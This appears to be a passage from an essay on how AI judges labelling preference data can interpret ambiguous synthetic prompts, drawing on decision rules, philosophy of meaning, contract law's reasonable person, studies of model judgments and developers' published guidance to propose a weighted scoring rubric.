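A judge that assumes a sensible sender can reward a response that most real senders don't want. Suppose that 40 percent of the people who want a bio for Alex want a professional one, 60 percent want a dating profile, and everyone types the same short prompt. A sensible person who wanted a dating profile would usually say so, and might send the bare prompt only a fifth as often as someone who wanted a professional bio. The weight on the professional bio is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.77. Writing the professional bio beats asking a question when that weight is above 0.75, so the judge rewards the bio.

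This version sets a clear convention that people could learn. But it describes how people ought to write requests, and an assistant also has to serve people who write them differently.

### Three rules for choosing a response

In the bio example, response A is a professional bio, B covers both work and private life, and C asks what the bio is for. A judge could pick the best response for the likeliest reading, the one with the highest average value, or the one with the smallest largest regret. Regret is the difference between what a response is worth to someone and what the best available response would be worth to them. A causes no regret for people who want a professional bio, but it is worth only 0.2 to people who want a dating profile, while C is worth 0.8 to them. The largest regret is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

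| Share who want a professional bio | 40% | 70% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the likeliest reading | C | A | A |
| Highest average value | C | C | A |
| Smallest worst-case regret | C | C | C |

At 40 percent, C is the best response for the likeliest reading only because none of the three responses is a dating profile. Suppose a model had written a dating profile worth 1.0 to people who want one and 0.2 to everyone else. Choosing the best response for the likeliest reading would then mean picking the profile, even though its average value would be 0.68, compared with 0.80 for C.

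The regret rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores how common each reading is. At 99 percent, it makes 99 people lose 0.2 each by answering a needless question to save one person 0.6. The average accounts for both the number of people and the size of their losses, so it is the best general rule when the shares are known.

Usually nobody knows the shares for a synthetic prompt, but a rough range can be enough. C has the highest average whenever between 30 and 70 percent of senders want a professional bio, so a developer who is confident that the share falls in that range can choose C. The regret rule is most useful when the developer can't even give a range.

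### Does a prompt that nobody sent have a meaning?

The standard assumes that a judge can interpret a synthetic prompt. Philosophers disagree about whether words mean anything when nobody meant anything by them.

In "Meaning" (1957), H. P. Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of what the speaker intends. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on an audience, partly through the audience recognising that intention. A host who says it's getting late may mean that the guests should go home, if she wants them to go and wants them to realise this.

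On this account, a synthetic prompt has no speaker's meaning unless the model that wrote it has such intentions. The developer intends to get training data, not a bio. The best reply comes from Grice's later work. He separated what a speaker means on one occasion from what a sentence means in a language, and explained sentence meaning by what people generally use the sentence to mean. "Write a short bio for Alex" therefore has a meaning in English even if nobody sends it. A judge can use that meaning to mark down a response that contains a recipe, but not to decide which kind of bio is best, because that depends on the speaker's intentions.

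The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took the stricter view in "Against Theory" (1982) that the meaning of a text is simply what its author intended. They imagine a walker who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem written in the sand, and then a wave leaves the next stanza below it. If the walker decides that the sea made the marks by accident, they argue, then the marks only looked like words. They also consider computers, and conclude that the only real question is whether a computer can have intentions.

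Even marks made by accident can have a conditional meaning, which is what they would mean if someone used them. A walker who comes across stanzas formed by accident could copy them into a letter and mean every word, and could work out what they would mean to the recipient before deciding to do so. Judging by what a reasonable requester would want requires only this conditional meaning, since the standard asks what people would want if they sent the prompt. It also fits the developers' purpose, because they include synthetic prompts as practice for real requests, so what matters is what real people would want when they use those words.

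Jerrold Levinson's hypothetical intentionalism, a theory of literature from the 1990s, is closer to the reasonable-requester standard. He holds that a work means what a well-informed reader would most reasonably think its author intended, given the text and its public context, even if the author secretly intended something else.

This would let a judge interpret a prompt without access to anyone's private thoughts. However, Levinson's readers form hypotheses about a real author, and he accepts that in ordinary conversation we want to know what the speaker actually meant. A request for a bio is much more like conversation than literature. A defender could reply that readers can imagine an author, as Alexander Nehamas proposed in "The Postulated Author" (1981), but then something must limit what the judge imagines. The whole range of senders provides this limit, because hypotheses about what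 real people want can be false. Using the whole range also avoids the search for a single best hypothesis when senders want different things.

### The reasonable person in contract law

When the parties to a contract say they meant different things, a judge applying the objective theory of contract asks what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had been drinking used the back of a restaurant bill to write an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000, and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously.

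*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) discusses a case that went the other way. A television advertisement showed prizes for Pepsi points, including a fighter jet. The judge dismissed a claim based on the advertisement because "no reasonable, objective person" would have understood it as an offer. Arbel asks how a judge alone in her chambers could know what the teenagers Pepsi was targeting had thought.

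Courts use an objective test mainly because they can't look inside people's minds, and because nobody could rely on an agreement if the other party could escape it by claiming a private meaning. Only the first reason applies fully to preference data, because when an assistant misunderstands a request, only the requester loses anything. The standard therefore makes sense as a substitute for missing intent, but not as grounds for overruling a real requester who explains what they meant. Similarly, if both parties to a contract understood a word in the same unusual way, American courts generally use that meaning.

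Sometimes a request has no single reasonable reading. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, two traders agreed on a sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, one sailing in October and the other in December, and the traders said they had meant different ones. The court found for the buyer, and lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two had never agreed on anything. An assistant given a similarly ambiguous request can do better by asking which ship the requester means.

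Lawyers also debate whether the reasonable person represents how people behave or how they should behave. Arbel traces the idea to an English case of 1837, in which the standard was "a man of ordinary prudence". A century later, the American judge Learned Hand held that common practice can't be the final measure, because some precautions are necessary even if everyone neglects them. The likeliest sender and the whole range of senders are based on how people behave, while the sensible sender is based partly on how they should.

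Ordinary people seem to consider both what is average and what is ideal when they judge what is reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) cites a survey by Kevin Tobia in which people's judgments of a reasonable amount, such as the number of weeks a building project may run late, tended to fall between the amounts they considered average and ideal.

### How well models judge reasonableness

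An AI judge can apply the standard only if it can estimate well what people consider reasonable. To test whether language models can, Arbel repeated three experiments on human judgment with models as participants. In one of the original experiments, Christopher Jaeger had people rate how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution, and varied how many people normally take it and how much it costs.

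| Change in the negligence rating, on a 21-point scale | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of people take the precaution, instead of 10 percent | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| The precaution is cheap, instead of expensive | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Six of the seven models gave more weight to custom than to cost, as people did. Legal textbooks treat cost as more important, so the models couldn't have matched people just by repeating the textbooks. But the models exaggerated both effects, and the effect of cost among people was small enough to be due to chance. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. If the same is true of requests, a judge may list the right readings of a prompt but give them the wrong weights.

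Patel and colleagues asked 26 models what amount would be reasonable in each of 25 situations. They compared the answers with those of 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and half ideal ones. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but usually varied less. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, nearly all the models answered 24.

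The models' answers were also more favourable to governments and companies than people's answers were. The median number of days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 among models and 10 among people. The median share of profits that a car manufacturer should spend on additional safety features was 5 percent among models and 15 percent among people.

Some of these answers may reflect memorised rules rather than opinions. American law sets a 90-day period for carrying out a deportation order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Either way, a judge that gives the same answer every time represents a range of senders poorly.

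### What developers tell their models

Leading developers already give their models similar guidance. In *Claude's Constitution*, announced in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving a single word could be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so a substantial rewrite would be too liberal. Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but warns against unnecessary questions on simple tasks.

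For borderline requests, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message. Claude should look for the best way to respond to all of them, since its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices". It should consider the whole range of senders and pay extra attention to the stakes. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Anthropic uses the exercise mainly to think about harm, but it works equally well for deciding what kind of bio people want.

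Another of Anthropic's examples resembles response B. A company instructs Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The company may have wanted English in every case, or it may have wanted formality and not thought about other languages. If Claude can't tell which, it might reply formally in both English and French.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Spec and acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet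 it.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, reasoning that users' comments and context are the evidence of what they prefer. Synthetic prompts contain no such evidence from a real user.

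Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations all support the same answer. A developer who writes a rubric should take this seriously, since examples that have the same answer under every reading can't show a judge what to do when readings conflict.

OpenAI's guidance also suggests that a judge shouldn't idealize the sender so far that it goes beyond sensible wording and rewards responses for what people ought to want. OpenAI rejected something similar in an earlier explanation of the Model Spec, reasoning that if its models obeyed only the instructions that fit the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. A judge that corrected people's wishes would have the same problem.

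### Turning the standard into a rubric

A rubric for the whole range of senders could have five steps:

1. The developer describes the setting, such as a writing assistant in a company's email program.
2. Before seeing any responses, the judge lists the plausible readings of the prompt and gives each a weight.
3. The judge scores every response under each reading separately, as if the requester had said that this was what they wanted.
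4. If a response is a clarifying question, the judge scores what the person would get after replying and subtracts a cost for the delay.
5. A program multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up, and stores both with the label.

Here is an invented example for "Make this email better", sent with a draft attached.

| | Correct the language only | Make it more persuasive | Make it shorter | Average |
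|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60% | 25% | 15% | |
| Light edit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Complete rewrite | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Light edit that states its assumption and offers alternatives | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Question about what to improve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The edit that states its assumption does well for the reason OpenAI gives in the job example. Most people get what they want at once, and the others can see what went wrong and correct it.

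A different setting can change the result. In an app for language learners, the weights might be 95 percent for correcting the language, 3 percent for persuasion and 2 percent for length. The light edit then scores 0.97, the version with alternatives 0.93 and the question 0.80. The rubric therefore doesn't need a special rule to discourage needless questions. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, a direct answer scores close to 1, and a question scores lower because it delays the help.

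A developer who stores the weights can check which labels would change if the weights were wrong. If the other two readings keep their relative shares, the light edit beats the complete rewrite as long as more than 38 percent of senders want only corrections, so that label would stay the same even if the weights were far off. The version with alternatives beats the question by only 0.01. A small error could reverse that order, so the developer should probably discard the pair.

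A rubric this long could also make the judge worse. He and colleagues got their weakest trained model from their most elaborate judging instructions. Giving the judge each step in a separate call might help, but a developer would have to compare models trained each way to find out.

### Whose idea of reasonable?

The people a judge treats as typical may not be typical of the users. Patel and colleagues found that, across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of white people, men, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of the contrasting groups. The differences were small but appeared in every model family. Malaviya and colleagues similarly found that models' default answers seemed to suit some groups better than others.

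Describing the setting helps with part of this problem. Arbel notes that when a business aims an advertisement at a particular audience, such as children, the US Federal Trade Commission considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group. An AI judge for a homework app could likewise imagine 12-year-olds instead of adults. But a general chatbot has users of every kind, so the judge can infer little from the setting about who sent a message.

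Any rule based on averages puts people with unusual but legitimate requests at a disadvantage. Taking account of the stakes can protect some of them, provided the scale can reflect severe harm. Suppose 50 people ask how much ibuprofen they can take for a headache, and one has kidney disease, which can make the drug dangerous. A one-line warning wastes the other 49 people's time, which lowers the score by 0.02 for each of them, or 0.98 in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning can raise the score by at most 1 for the person who needs it, so the gain and loss nearly cancel out. If a dangerous answer can score −10, the warning is clearly worth including.

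Requesters with unusual needs can also say what they want, but that helps only if the model follows what they say. A model trained on many labels favouring a professional bio might write one even when the prompt mentions a funeral. Developers can guard against this by using the judge's list of readings to write more specific versions of each prompt. If a version states that the bio is for a funeral programme, the judge gives that reading all the weight, and the preferred answer changes to fit it.

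The most serious objection is that an AI judge may mistake its own habits for what is reasonable. Legal scholars have long made this complaint about human judges. Arbel quotes Mayo Moran's remark that the reasonable person often seems to bear "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". He also cites an experiment in which people assessing others' harmful actions relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person.

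An AI judge could do the same by giving the most weight to the reading it would have chosen anyway. Writing the weights down makes them easier to check, but it can make a guess look like a measurement. A developer could have several models propose weights, though Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

### Checking the weights against real requesters

To check the weights given to different readings of a request, a developer could ask a random sample of users what they want when they send a request, before they see an answer. The form should include a "something else" option, which would reveal readings the judge had missed.

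For a very common prompt, the developer can estimate the shares directly. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ senders wants a professional bio, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 60 out of 100 senders want a professional bio, the true share is probably between 50 and 70 percent. That whole range is below the 75 percent at which the bio becomes a better response than the clarifying question, so 100 people are enough to settle the label. If 72 out of 100 want a bio, the range is 63 to 81 percent, which includes 75, so the label remains uncertain. The developer would need about 860 people to reduce the margin of error to 3 points.

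Most prompts are too rare for this, but the developer can test the judge across many different prompts with just one requester for each. Among all the readings to which the judge gives a weight of about 0.9, roughly 90 percent should turn out to be what the requester wanted. If only 75 percent do, the judge is overconfident. One simple correction raises every weight to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

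$$w'(g \mid x,c) = \frac{w(g \mid x,c)^{\alpha}}{\sum_h w(h \mid x,c)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. In the bio example, the professional bio would then tie with the clarifying question instead of clearly beating it.

The developer should check different kinds of requests and groups of users separately, because a judge can be overconfident about bios and too cautious about emails, and the two errors can cancel out in the overall result. Some users will ignore the form, and those who fill it in may have more time or clearer goals than the rest.

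A correction based on real prompts may not work for synthetic ones, which are often longer and more specific. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping only synthetic prompts that closely resemble the real ones. This filter would probably remove many of the Evol-Instruct prompts because of their arbitrary constraints.
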